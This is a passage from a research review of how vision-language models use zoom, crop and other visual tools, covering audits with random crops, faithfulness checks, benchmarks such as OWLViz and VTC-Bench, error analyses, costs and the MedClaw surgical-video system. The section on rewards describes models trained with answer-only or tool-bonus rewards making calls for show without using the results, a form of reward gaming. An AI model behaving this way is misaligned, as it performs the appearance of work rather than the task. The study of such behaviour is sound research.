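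Ma and colleagues got clearer evidence from a second experiment, in which they repeated the training without any tools and compared the models' tool-free accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 64.4% after training without tools and 63.6% after training with them. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 67.8% without and 68.1% with. Training on the questions improved tool-free accuracy by about the same amount whether or not the models could zoom during training.

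Training also made the tool less harmful, as both models turned steadily fewer right answers into wrong ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the main improvement was that tool calls caused fewer of these errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly stopped losing right answers on questions where it made no call, which suggests that the tool description had been distracting it. When the researchers showed it the description but blocked the tool, its average score fell from 48.4% to 42.6%.

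The number of answers corrected by tool calls rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it declined in Qwen3-VL-8B. This is partly because the models could answer more questions alone, which left fewer and harder ones for the tool. But even on questions that a model had never learned to answer alone, its calls became barely more successful.

Zooming might still have helped with many of those questions. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions from three of the tests that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong with the tool and also got wrong without it, both before and after training. The model didn't call the tool on 271 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. On the other 99 questions, it cropped the wrong place 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times. The tool's small contribution therefore reflects how the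 model used it as much as the value of zooming.

### Removing tools and replacing crops

In August 2026, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, reported a more direct test of whether models use the crops they request. They audited six open models on five benchmarks with three interventions:

- **Removing tools.** The same model answers with a prompt that offers no tools.
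- **Replacing every crop.** Whenever the model requests a crop, the system returns one of the same shape from a random place in the same picture.
- **Replacing one crop.** The system keeps the text up to and including the call fixed, then compares the model's preference for the correct answer after the real crop and after a random one.

Having tools helped in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average effect was about 4 points. The largest gain was 21.3 points, for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe, while the effect for DeepEyes on V\*Bench was 0.0 points. Tools lowered accuracy in some cases, and the largest loss was 3.7 points, for Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a test with detailed real-world images.

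Even these gains don't all come from the crops. Thyme, which writes code to edit images, scored 6.3 points higher on MME-RealWorld-Lite with tools than without. When Wang and colleagues replaced its crops with random ones, its score rose by another point. The gain over the no-tools run likely comes from the prompt. To remove the tools, they replaced each model's own instructions with a short general prompt, and Thyme may do better with the instructions it had in training.

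The table gives accuracy on V\*Bench.

| Model | No tools (%) | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Random crops, forced answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | n/a |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | n/a |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | n/a |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

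DeepEyes requested about one crop per question but did just as well with random crops. Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, so its crops could hardly have affected its results.

What the crops show clearly affects the last three models, but the drop with random crops overstates how much they depend on the correct ones. The models often identified a crop as wrong and called the tool again until they reached the limit of 12 calls. Mini-o3 did this on 84.8% of questions, and a run that ends without an answer counts as wrong. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit (last column), Qwen3-VL-8B recovered most of its loss, but Mini-o3 still did very badly.

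Even with forced answers, all three models scored lower with random crops than with no tools. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 18 points lower with random crops than with real ones, but only 7 points higher with real crops than with no tools. A test that only corrupts the tool results would therefore greatly overstate how much the model gains from them, because part of the drop is harm from the bad crops.

The type of corruption also matters. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with black images and without any forced answers, about twice its score with random crops. In one example, it described the black image as a technical problem and answered from the original photograph. But random noise was as damaging as random crops, so an obviously faulty result isn't always less harmful than a believable one.

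### How much one crop changes the answer

To measure the effect of a single crop, Wang and colleagues stopped the model before and after a call and read the probabilities it gave to the answer options. They calculated the gap between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one:

gap = P(correct answer) − P(most likely wrong answer)

Suppose the gap is 0.20 before a call, 0.70 after the real crop and 0.35 after a random crop. The real crop came with a rise of 0.50, but 0.15 of that also came with an irrelevant picture. The researchers credit only the difference to the content of the crop:

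visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop = 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35

Wang and colleagues averaged the results from three random crops for each call. On V\*Bench, DeepEyes's gap rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so the crop's content accounted for only 0.05 of the rise. They conclude that making the call pushes the model towards its answer whatever the crop shows. The test could also understate how well DeepEyes could already answer before the call, because its training may have led it to commit to an answer only after a crop.

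For Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, random crops left the gap almost unchanged, while real crops raised it by 0.20. But 64% of the model's calls came when the gap was already above 0.95, so it could hardly rise further. On the remaining calls, the crop's content added an average of 0.55 to the gap.

In Mini-o3, the first crop was worth 0.10 on average, while crops from the fourth onwards were worth 0.01. Longer searches may simply involve harder questions, but the result suggests that late crops rarely help answer them.

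### Which runs supply the gain

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort trajectories into four groups. The first group made no calls. They named the others as follows:

- In "Calling Without Looking", the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop in the trajectory was worth at least 0.01.
- In "Looking Without Planning", at least one crop was useful, but the model kept calling after the gap passed 0.95 or used up all its calls.
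- "Calibrated" trajectories used a helpful crop and stopped in time.

The table shows how common each group was on V\*Bench and how much of the total gain over no tools came from calibrated trajectories.

| Model | No call (%) | Calling without looking (%) | Looking without planning (%) | Calibrated (%) | Total gain (points) | Gain from calibrated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
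| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, essentially all of the gain comes from 20.9% of trajectories, or about 40 of the 191 questions on V\*Bench. These trajectories add 7.6 points, and small losses in the other groups reduce the total gain to 6.9 points, or about 13 more right answers.

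Some of this concentration follows from how the groups are defined. A trajectory counts as calibrated only if a crop moved the model towards the correct answer, so this group should show a gain. If the model already strongly favours the correct answer, the trajectory goes into "Calling Without Looking", where there is little room to improve. The division still shows how seldom the tool was useful. The finding also held for other cut-offs and on HR-Bench 4K, where 10.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's trajectories accounted for 4.4 points of its 5.0-point gain.

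"Calling Without Looking" also covers two different situations. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly called when it already favoured the right answer, which wastes time but rarely does harm. DeepEyes often called when it was still uncertain, but gained nothing from the crop. Across three of the models, the reasoning before the call already contained the final answer in about 58% of these trajectories, compared with 28% of calibrated ones.

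### Whether the crop shows the right object

A simpler check is to look at the crops. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether any crop in a trajectory showed an object or region mentioned in the question, and called tool use "faithful" if one did. On V\*Bench, tool use was faithful in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's.

Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, to make better crops. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and writes Python code to edit images. Its reward combines the answer with the quality of the tool results:

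reward = *w*₁ × answer score + *w*₂ × average tool score

For the tool score, another VLM receives the question and the crop, but not CodeV's reasoning, and judges whether the crop contains useful evidence. The answer has more weight than the tool score. The table gives each model's accuracy and the percentage of all questions that it answered correctly with a faithful crop.

| Model | V\*Bench accuracy (%) | V\*Bench, correct and faithful (%) | HR-Bench 4K accuracy (%) | HR-Bench 4K, correct and faithful (%) |
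|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 76.8 | 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 70.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 73.1 | 24.7 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 33.5 |

A model can score high on V\*Bench without making relevant crops. CodeV and DeepEyes both scored 84.8%, although CodeV made relevant crops much more often. Thyme scored only two points lower and almost never made a relevant crop, mainly because it rarely called a tool.

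A relevant crop may also go unused. When Hou and colleagues replaced CodeV's crops with random ones, its reasoning changed in 82.7% of trajectories and its later tool use in 44.5%, but its final answer in only 8.9%. It often reasoned without the crop instead and reached the same answer. DeepEyes changed its answer in 5.2% of trajectories and Pixel Reasoner in 1.0%. CodeV therefore relies more on its crops than the other two do, but most of its answers don't depend on them.

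### Do rewards for correct answers cause poor tool use?

Wang and colleagues suggest that these habits come from reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the crop supplied the evidence, showed an empty wall or came after five unnecessary calls. GRPO then makes every call in a successful run more likely. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because nobody has trained models that differ only in the reward and audited them in the same way.

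Hou and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2025, and their reward experiment comes closest to testing it. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they got an average of 67.5% on perception benchmarks by rewarding accuracy alone and 69.7% with CodeV's full reward, so judging the crops helped somewhat. But the model rewarded only for accuracy gradually stopped using tools, which is a different problem from making useless calls.

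Rewarding tool use may cause some useless calls. DeepEyes, the clearest case of a model calling tools without looking at the results, was trained with a bonus for correct answers that involved a tool. *FaithEyes* (2026) argues that such a bonus makes calls more frequent without making their results more useful. Ma and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers with a call. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, calls then corrected more wrong answers but also turned more right answers wrong. Removing the bonus would avoid this incentive, but an answer-only reward does not favour useful calls either.

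### Doing without the crop

If crops contribute so little, a system might not need to return them. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 example trajectories. One received each crop it requested, and the other, called TextCall, received only a short message saying that the system had skipped the image. TextCall averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for the version with crops, and was about 29% faster on V\*Bench.

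Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is its text, which specifies what to look for and where. In a smaller experiment, removing the reasoning from the training examples lowered average accuracy by 11.3 points, and removing the coordinates lowered it by 6.8.

However, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 73.9% on the same six benchmarks when it answers directly, higher than either trained version. Training improved the model only relative to the 60.8% it averaged in the tool-calling format before training. The experiment shows that the crops added nothing in this set-up, but it does not show that the text improved on direct answering, because neither trained version did. It also used one model and one training run for each version.

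Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, kept the benefit of zooming but moved it into training. Their method works as follows:

1. A program finds objects in a large image and crops regions that cover less than about a tenth of it.
2. Large VLMs write questions about each crop and answer them several times. The researchers keep a question only if the answers mostly agree.
3. The program returns to the full image, draws a box around the region and adds a note to the question about where to look.
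4. A smaller model practises on the full image by reinforcement learning, with the answer from the crop as the correct one.

At test time, the small model receives the full image with no box and answers without tools. The idea is that the large models read the detail reliably in the crop, and the small model learns to find and read it in the full image.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 74,000 such questions, which raised its average on four tests of fine detail from 76.5% to 81.9%. The original Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.1% when it could zoom, and the best tool-using agent in the comparison, a 30-billion-parameter model, scored 80.5%. The trained model was also about ten times faster than the tool-using systems. These results show that a single model can match the benefit of zooming, but not that training is inherently better, because the trained model had extra training that Qwen3-VL-8B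 with tools did not.

Writing the 10,000 training questions from crops instead of the full image raised the average score on six tests from 66.9% to 70.9%. Without the boxes during training, the average was 68.0%.

Training didn't make zooming redundant, though. Wei and colleagues also built ZoomBench, which has 845 questions that a model can answer from either the full image or a crop of the right region. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.9% with the full image and 63.1% with the crop. After training, the scores rose to 58.1% and 73.4%. The gap shrank from 25 points to 15, so a perfectly chosen crop would still help considerably. Choosing the right crop is difficult, as the wrong crops in Ma and colleagues' study show.

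### Text readers, detectors and depth estimators

A crop only enlarges part of a picture the model already has. A depth estimator or text reader supplies a measurement or transcription that the model might not be able to produce itself, so its results could matter much more than a crop. A wrong result from one of these tools could also be harder to notice than a crop of the wrong place, which often looks wrong.

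Wang and colleagues propose versions of their test for these tools. For a text reader, the test would replace the returned text with text from another part of the image, or remove it. For a detector, it would move the box or place it at random. The rest of the method would stay the same, including the comparison of the model's preferences after real and false results. No published study appears to have run these tests as of early December 2026.

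The closest evidence comes from ToolGate, which Liu and colleagues published two months before the audit. Their agent could crop images and call a text reader, two kinds of detector, a segmenter and a depth estimator. In one experiment, they trained their classifier on other benchmarks and applied it to a large model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The classifier cut the average number of calls per question from 1.34 to 0.20. Accuracy barely changed, going from 75.2% to 75.3%, so most of the calls were evidently unnecessary.

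That experiment combines crops with the results of vision experts, so it can't show how much each tool contributed. The tools do seem to differ in how useful they are. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B, the agent reached 72.1% accuracy using a classifier whose only input was which tool the model had requested, compared with 72.5% using the full classifier and 70.8% using none. Asking the model itself to judge whether each call was worthwhile more than doubled the number of calls and cut accuracy to 60.0%.

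Liu and colleagues' experiment with false detector reports resembles the test that Wang and colleagues propose. The experiment shows how far a false report can mislead a model, but it doesn't show how much real detections help an agent.

Zhou and colleagues had a model diagnose OpenVLHarness's failures and judge whether each tool result was correct and relevant. These judgements can identify a bad result, but they can't show whether the orchestrator would have answered differently with a good one.

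Janjua and colleagues' comparison of faulty and accurate depth values provides some of the missing evidence for depth. On questions with five markers, GPT-5 Mini's score differed by more than 20 points between the two, whereas using random crops made almost no difference to DeepEyes. An orchestrator that had to request the depth values itself might gain less.

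## Benchmarks and error analyses: where orchestrators fail

When a run fails, the orchestrator may have called the wrong tool, the tool may have returned a false result, or the orchestrator may have misused a correct result. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors. Two benchmarks from 2026, OWLViz and VTC-Bench, contain questions that are hard to answer without tools. Several researchers have also traced failures to the step that caused them.

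### OWLViz: agents that barely use their tools

*OWLViz* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) contains 248 short questions about photographs. One asks how many umbrellas in a busy street have three or more colours. An agent could reach the answer, two, by detecting the umbrellas, cropping each one and counting its colours. Other questions come with dark or blurred pictures that may need enhancing, or require a web search for facts such as the name of a road in Fairfax, Virginia.

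College students answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, typically in under a minute each. The table compares single models with agents built on GPT-4o. DynaSaur writes its own tools in Python, while HF Agent comes with ready-made tools for images and web browsing.

| System | Correct according to a GPT-4o judge (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tools | 27.09 | 21.51 |
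| GPT-4o, no tools | 19.52 | 16.33 |
| DynaSaur | 26.67 | 16.23 |
| HF Agent | 24.08 | 18.32 |
| ViperGPT | 12.35 | 7.56 |
| LLaVA-Plus | 2.50 | 0.00 |

All the agents scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4o on its own is the fairer comparison. DynaSaur beat GPT-4o by seven points according to the judge, about the margin of error for a test this small, and tied with it on exact matches. The results therefore don't show that tools made GPT-4o worse. The scores are low partly because Nguyen and colleagues chose questions that large commercial models had failed.

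Nguyen and colleagues read DynaSaur's programs and found that it often wrote its reasoning as code comments, then answered without running any vision tool. They then instructed it to check each answer with at least one tool. In a sample of 100 questions, uses of a text reader rose from 34 to 262 and uses of the object detector YOLO from 1 to 120. Exact-match accuracy rose only from 9% to 11%, so the lack of tool use explains little of the failure.

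An agent can use tools sensibly and still fail. In one example, DynaSaur had to name the shop across the street from a plot of land for sale. It read the text in the picture, found the correct address by searching the web and looked up nearby businesses. It answered "Starbucks Coffee", but the accepted answers were "Wheat Bay" and "Uniquely Chengdu". It probably needed a street-level view to determine which business was opposite.

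Newer models differ widely in how often they skip their tools. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of OpenVLHarness, Qwen3-VL-8B made no tool call on 28.9% of questions, compared with 25.3% for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-6 family, and 2.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The questions and tools differ from those in OWLViz, but the strongest current models seem much less likely to answer without calling a tool.

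### VTC-Bench: chains of image operations

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VTC-Bench*, test whether models can combine many small operations. Their 680 problems come with 32 operations from OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, in four groups:

- Geometric operations rotate, flip, crop or resize a picture.
- Enhancement operations remove noise, adjust contrast or isolate a range of colours.
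- Feature extraction finds edges, lines, circles and connected regions.
- Drawing operations add lines and outlines, or measure the area and perimeter of a shape.

None of these is a trained vision expert model, so VTC-Bench mainly tests whether a model can plan and give precise inputs. To count touching objects, for example, a model might separate them from the background, split them apart and count the connected regions.

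Each problem has a reference chain of operations, which Gemini 3 Pro drafted and researchers checked. The average chain has five calls. The main score is the percentage of correct answers, but Zhu and colleagues also measure the model's own chain. They work backwards from the final result to find the "effective" calls, meaning those that contributed to it, and then calculate

efficiency = effective calls / all calls

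length error = average of |calls in the reference chain − calls the model made|

If the reference chain has five calls and the model makes eight, two of which contribute to the answer, its efficiency is 25% and its length error is 3. Neither measure depends on whether the model chose the same operations as the reference. For example, a model that makes five useless calls would have a length error of zero.

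The table gives results for models that called the operations through a fixed set of functions.

| Model | Accuracy without tools (%) | Accuracy with tools (%) | Calls per problem | Effective calls | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.41 | 51.03 | 5.04 | 1.84 | 36.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.47 | 50.74 | 1.89 | 1.20 | 63.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.03 | 40.74 | 13.23 | 2.22 | 16.78 |
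| o3 | 31.91 | 36.76 | 9.77 | 1.68 | 17.20 |
| GPT-4o | 24.26 | 33.82 | 2.26 | 1.38 | 61.06 |
| DeepEyes | 26.47 | 29.26 | 1.90 | 1.21 | 63.68 |

GPT-5.2 and o3 worked largely by trial and error, and about five in six of their calls contributed nothing to the answer. Zhu and colleagues also criticise models for making far fewer calls than the reference solutions. But many problems evidently have shorter solutions than the reference, since Gemini 3 Flash almost matched Gemini 3 Pro with fewer than two calls per problem.

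Tools helped most when a simple correction was enough. On rotated or flipped images, they raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 51.11% to 73.33%, or ten more correct answers out of 45. On counting, which requires more precise tool settings, its accuracy fell from 42.35% to 35.29%, or six fewer correct answers out of 85. Most of the open models gained little, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 30.74% to 28.68%.

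The transcripts contain two typical failures. In one, a model draws circles and lines at guessed coordinates instead of running an operation to find them. In the other, it accepts an intermediate result as the answer without checking it against the picture. When Zhu and colleagues gave three models the reference chain of operations, accuracy improved only modestly, and hardly at all for DeepEyes. The models therefore struggle to carry out the operations as well as to choose them. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the scores.

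### Separating the call, the result and its use

Zhang and colleagues examined 20 failures from each sub-task of BLINK and MMVP and sorted them by what the model had misperceived:

| Type of error | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine spatial reasoning, such as linking a circle in the sky to a nearby car | 24 |
| Missing small parts of objects | 17 |
| Confusing markers that are close together | 15 |
| Misjudging the relative positions of objects | 14 |
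| Misjudging orientation, such as which bicycle pedal is the left one | 13 |
| Other | 17 |

These percentages don't show how common each error is overall, because every sub-task supplied the same number of failures. It is also unclear which system made the errors. VipAct got only about 11 of the 124 depth questions wrong, so a sample of 20 depth failures must include repeated runs or failures by GPT-4o without tools.

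The categories also don't show which step failed. Suppose the final answer treats a circle in the sky as marking the car. The orchestrator may have misread the circle at the start and requested the wrong measurement. The visual prompt agent may have described the circle incorrectly, or the orchestrator may have ignored a correct description. Better instructions might fix the wrong request, but an incorrect description requires a better tool.

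The next table sorts failures by step instead, using cases from throughout the literature.

| Where the run fails | Documented cases |
|---|---|
| **Call:** the orchestrator makes no call, picks the wrong tool or gives it the wrong input | DynaSaur answers from comments in its own code. Models on VTC-Bench draw lines at guessed coordinates. Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B omits the call that submits its result. |
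| **Missing tool:** no available tool can supply the evidence | ViperGPT and VisProg can't locate BLINK's red circles. DynaSaur can't see which shop is across the street. |
| **Result:** the tool returns something false, and the orchestrator accepts it | A segmenter misses objects in a crowd. VipAct's agent misjudges the height of some apples. |
| **Use:** the tool is right, but the orchestrator misreads or rejects the result | GPT-5 Mini misreads depth maps. An illusion agent calls a visibly curved line straight. |
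| **Reasoning:** the orchestrator has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion | REDI finds no objects in either of two groups and answers that their numbers differ. |

VipAct's perceptual errors could belong in the call, result or use rows, and only the trajectories would show which.

Zhou and colleagues diagnosed OpenVLHarness's failures when Qwen3-VL-8B was the orchestrator. Their diagnoses agreed with human judgements on 92 of 100 sampled cases. Wrong tool results caused 75% of failures on counting and locating objects. On questions that required searching for information, the most common cause was a missing tool call (49%). Failures on spatial and general questions came from both missing calls and faulty reasoning. The orchestrator rarely misused a correct result.

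Most counting errors came from crowded pictures. On the counting benchmark FSC-147, Qwen3-VL-8B with tools gave the exact number for 73.8% of pictures with up to ten objects, 32.9% of those with 21 to 50, and 6.5% of those with more than 100. With tools, a stronger orchestrator helped only a little. Exact-match accuracy ranged from 37.7% to 46.1% across orchestrators with tools, compared with 15.3% (Qwen3-VL-8B) to 44.0% (GPT-6 Astra) without them. The object-finding tool therefore seems to largely determine how accurate the system can be.

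Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis can predict which repair will work. They tried both clearer instructions and new tools on four benchmarks, two where the diagnosis mostly recommended clearer instructions and two where it mostly recommended new tools. On the first pair, rewriting the instructions raised scores by 4.1 and 3.7 points, while new tools added at most 0.2. On the second pair, new tools added 8.2 and 4.5 points, while rewriting the instructions lowered scores slightly. The diagnosis matched the better repair on all four benchmarks, though four is a small sample.

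Badly formatted calls seem to be a shrinking problem. *Agent-X* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often invented tools or broke the required format. By contrast, *EgoBench* (2026), a test for tool-using agents that work with first-person video, attributes most failures to misperception and faulty logic.

### How often agents notice a wrong result

A tool can fail with an error message or return a wrong value that looks normal. Fewer than 1% of the calls in Zhou and colleagues' runs returned an error, so nearly all wrong results must have come without warning.

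Agents are much worse at noticing this second kind of failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted faults into the tools of text-only agents. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms that happened to be right. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate when they miss a fault, the share of wrong values they really detect is

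(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.44

Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without extended reasoning, but they changed their plans more often and recovered from faults about equally often.

Agents may also abandon a correct answer when a tool returns a false result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested models with corrupted tool output on questions they could answer correctly without tools. The models adopted the false answer 56.4% of the time for search results, 33.5% for code results and 26.8% for replies from another agent. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), corrupted tools reduced the share of graded mathematics problems solved from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku and from 100% to 81.5% for the stronger Claude Sonnet. Each of these percentages comes from only about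 30 trials, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

There is less evidence from visual agents. Liu and colleagues gave a VLM false detector reports, which strongly influenced its judgement of what was in a picture, but they did not measure how often it noticed the error. When Wang and colleagues replaced crops with random noise, DeepEyes in one recorded case answered without mentioning the fault. No published experiment appears to report how often a visual agent notices a false depth map or text reading.

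### How errors compound, and what cross-checking changes

Errors compound across dependent calls, as they do across the steps of a VisProg program. If each of *n* steps is independently right with probability *p*, all of them are right with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.9 and five steps, the average length of VTC-Bench's reference chains, that probability is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Cross-checking can raise that figure considerably. Suppose each step settles a question with two possible answers, such as which circle is nearer. The orchestrator consults two sources that are each right 90% of the time. It accepts their answer if they agree and otherwise consults a third source, also right 90% of the time. Then

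step accuracy = P(both right) + P(they disagree) × 0.9

The result depends on whether the two sources make the same mistakes.

| Sources at each step | Both right (%) | Disagree (%) | Both wrong (%) | Step accuracy (%) | Five steps right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | n/a | n/a | n/a | 90.0 | 59 |
| Two, with independent errors | 81 | 18 | 1 | 97.2 | 87 |
| Two, with mostly shared errors | 88 | 4 | 8 | 91.6 | 64 |

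The check removes most of the loss when errors are independent, but it uses 2.18 calls per step instead of one. When errors are mostly shared, it gains only five points for nearly as many calls. VipAct's orchestrator and its agents are all GPT-4o, so they are likely to share errors. Using different models doesn't always prevent shared errors. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a misleading picture led both a tool and a VLM to the same wrong diagnosis.

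Real agents don't always lose accuracy as fast as the simple formula predicts. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), text agents succeeded on 91.2% of tasks that needed two chained calls, 87.5% of those that needed six and 85.0% of those that needed 14. If errors had compounded at the rate implied by the two-call result, success with 14 calls would have been 52%. The agents may have corrected some of their mistakes, or many failures may have had causes unrelated to the number of calls.

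With 30 calls, however, success fell to zero, almost entirely because the agents exceeded the task's budget. For long chains, the turn limit or token budget can therefore matter more than the accuracy of each call.

### What the calls cost

Zhou and colleagues measured how many tokens OpenVLHarness uses with GPT-6 Luna, a model whose reasoning effort users can adjust. They ran each set-up on more than 26,000 questions from 22 benchmarks. The table gives each set-up's average score and tokens per question.

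| Set-up | Score | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna alone, medium effort | 45.8 | 1,845 | 804 | $0.58 |
| Luna alone, maximum effort | 48.0 | 1,842 | 5,902 | $3.17 |
| Visual Sketchpad, medium effort | 45.5 | 21,695 | 1,339 | $1.89 |
| OpenVLHarness, medium effort | 56.5 | 17,358 | 594 | $0.92 |
| OpenVLHarness, maximum effort | 60.1 | 24,550 | 4,374 | $2.99 |

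At medium effort, OpenVLHarness used over nine times as many input tokens as Luna alone but cost only about 60% more. Most of those tokens were context repeated from earlier calls, which is cheaper to process. This comparison excludes the cost of running the vision experts and search services, so the full cost of OpenVLHarness is higher.

The experiment also controls for computation, which VipAct's evaluation did not. Luna alone at maximum effort cost more than three times as much as OpenVLHarness at medium effort and scored 8.5 points lower. Web search explains part of that gap, but extra reasoning did not make up for the lack of a vision expert on the five benchmarks for counting and locating objects. On those benchmarks, at least 90% of Luna's tool calls went to the object-finding tool, and OpenVLHarness scored 43.7 at medium effort, compared with 27.2 for Luna alone at maximum effort.

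Each additional right answer still takes many calls, because the tools also make some right answers wrong. With Luna, OpenVLHarness corrected 4,191 answers and spoiled 1,382, using about 12 calls per net correction. With GPT-6 Astra, it corrected 2,336 and spoiled 700, using 26 calls per net correction. Astra gets more questions right on its own, so the tools have fewer errors to fix.

Some tools also seem to help more than others. Across five orchestrators, using the camera-path estimator was associated with gains of 8 to 17 points over the same model without tools. For the depth estimator, the results ranged from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 3.4 points, the latter with Qwen3-VL-32B. The orchestrator often used other tools on the same questions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either tool.

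Skipping calls that are unlikely to help can reduce token use. Liu and colleagues' classifier cut it to 64–69% of its original level with little change in accuracy. Instructing the model to use tools sparingly saved only 1% of tokens and lowered accuracy by a point.

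## Evidence from systems built for surgery, laboratories and documents

Researchers have also built orchestrators for recordings of surgery, an X-ray microscope, scanned documents and photographs of diseased leaves. Only the microscope system has run on live equipment. The other three work on stored recordings or images, and each used more computation than its single-model baseline.

### MedClaw: surgical video through five tools

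MedClaw, which dates from August 2026, answers questions about long recordings of operations, such as what the surgeon did just after a given step. Fan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MedClaw*, use Claude Opus 4.8 as the orchestrator and give it only text. It has five tools:

- The first watches the whole video at low resolution, writes a timeline and picks out a likely stretch, then watches that stretch again at higher resolution.
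- The second describes any stretch the orchestrator chooses.
- The third describes a single frame.
- The fourth describes part of a frame.
- The fifth searches a collection of surgical texts.

The first two tools use a Gemini model, and the next two use GPT-5.5. Both models are general VLMs, so these four tools are specialised agents. MedClaw has no vision expert model, such as a detector of surgical instruments.

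The orchestrator can also consult written advice, which Fan and colleagues call skills. The most important skill is to examine the footage next to an event. Suppose the question is what happened after a small pad was placed between a nerve and a blood vessel. If the first tool finds the pad at 12 to 13 minutes, the orchestrator asks for a description of the next few minutes.

MedClaw wrote this advice itself after comparing its wrong answers to 60 practice questions with the correct ones. A new skill had to raise the average score on 40 other questions by more than 0.05 on a five-point scale, without lowering any score by two points or more. The first condition is loose, because a useless skill would pass it about a third of the time if scores typically vary by 0.8 points between runs.

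The test has 259 questions about 14 neurosurgery recordings from one hospital and 864 about narrated surgical lectures. GPT-5.5 gives each answer four scores from 1 to 5, for correctness, detail, context and grasp of timing, and the table shows their average. Temporal questions are about how the operation unfolds, and perception questions are about a single moment.

| System | Neurosurgery, temporal | Neurosurgery, perception | Lectures, temporal | Lectures, perception |
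|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone | 2.33 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 2.18 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 2.40 | 2.83 | 2.59 | 2.78 |
| MedClaw | 2.67 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 3.86 |

MedClaw has the highest score in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline. Fan and colleagues compare it with the Gemini model that processes the video, which is 3.5 Flash for neurosurgery and Flash-Lite for lectures. On neurosurgery, MedClaw averages 2.90 and 3.5 Flash averages 2.46, but Opus 4.8 alone averages 2.65, which cuts the lead to about 0.25. On the lectures, MedClaw averages 3.74, but the stronger Gemini model reaches 3.61 in a single pass.

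Fan and colleagues list GPT-5.5 as another baseline but give no score for it. The missing score matters because GPT-5.5 also drafted the neurosurgery questions and reference answers from a surgeon's notes and marked the results, so it may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. But its marks agreed well with a neurosurgeon's on 30 answers (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

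The choice of questions may also favor MedClaw. Fan and colleagues kept only questions that a model could answer from detailed observations of the relevant video segment, which is roughly what MedClaw's tools return. MedClaw still averaged only 2.54 out of 5 for correctness on neurosurgery.

### Which parts of MedClaw matter

Fan and colleagues changed one part at a time and repeated the neurosurgery test.

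| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full MedClaw | 2.90 |
| General hand-written advice in place of the learned skills | 2.77 |
| No second, closer viewing in the first tool | 2.74 |
| Video-R1-7B watches the video | 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B watches the video | 2.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as orchestrator | 2.57 |
| ReWatch-R1-7B watches the video | 2.56 |
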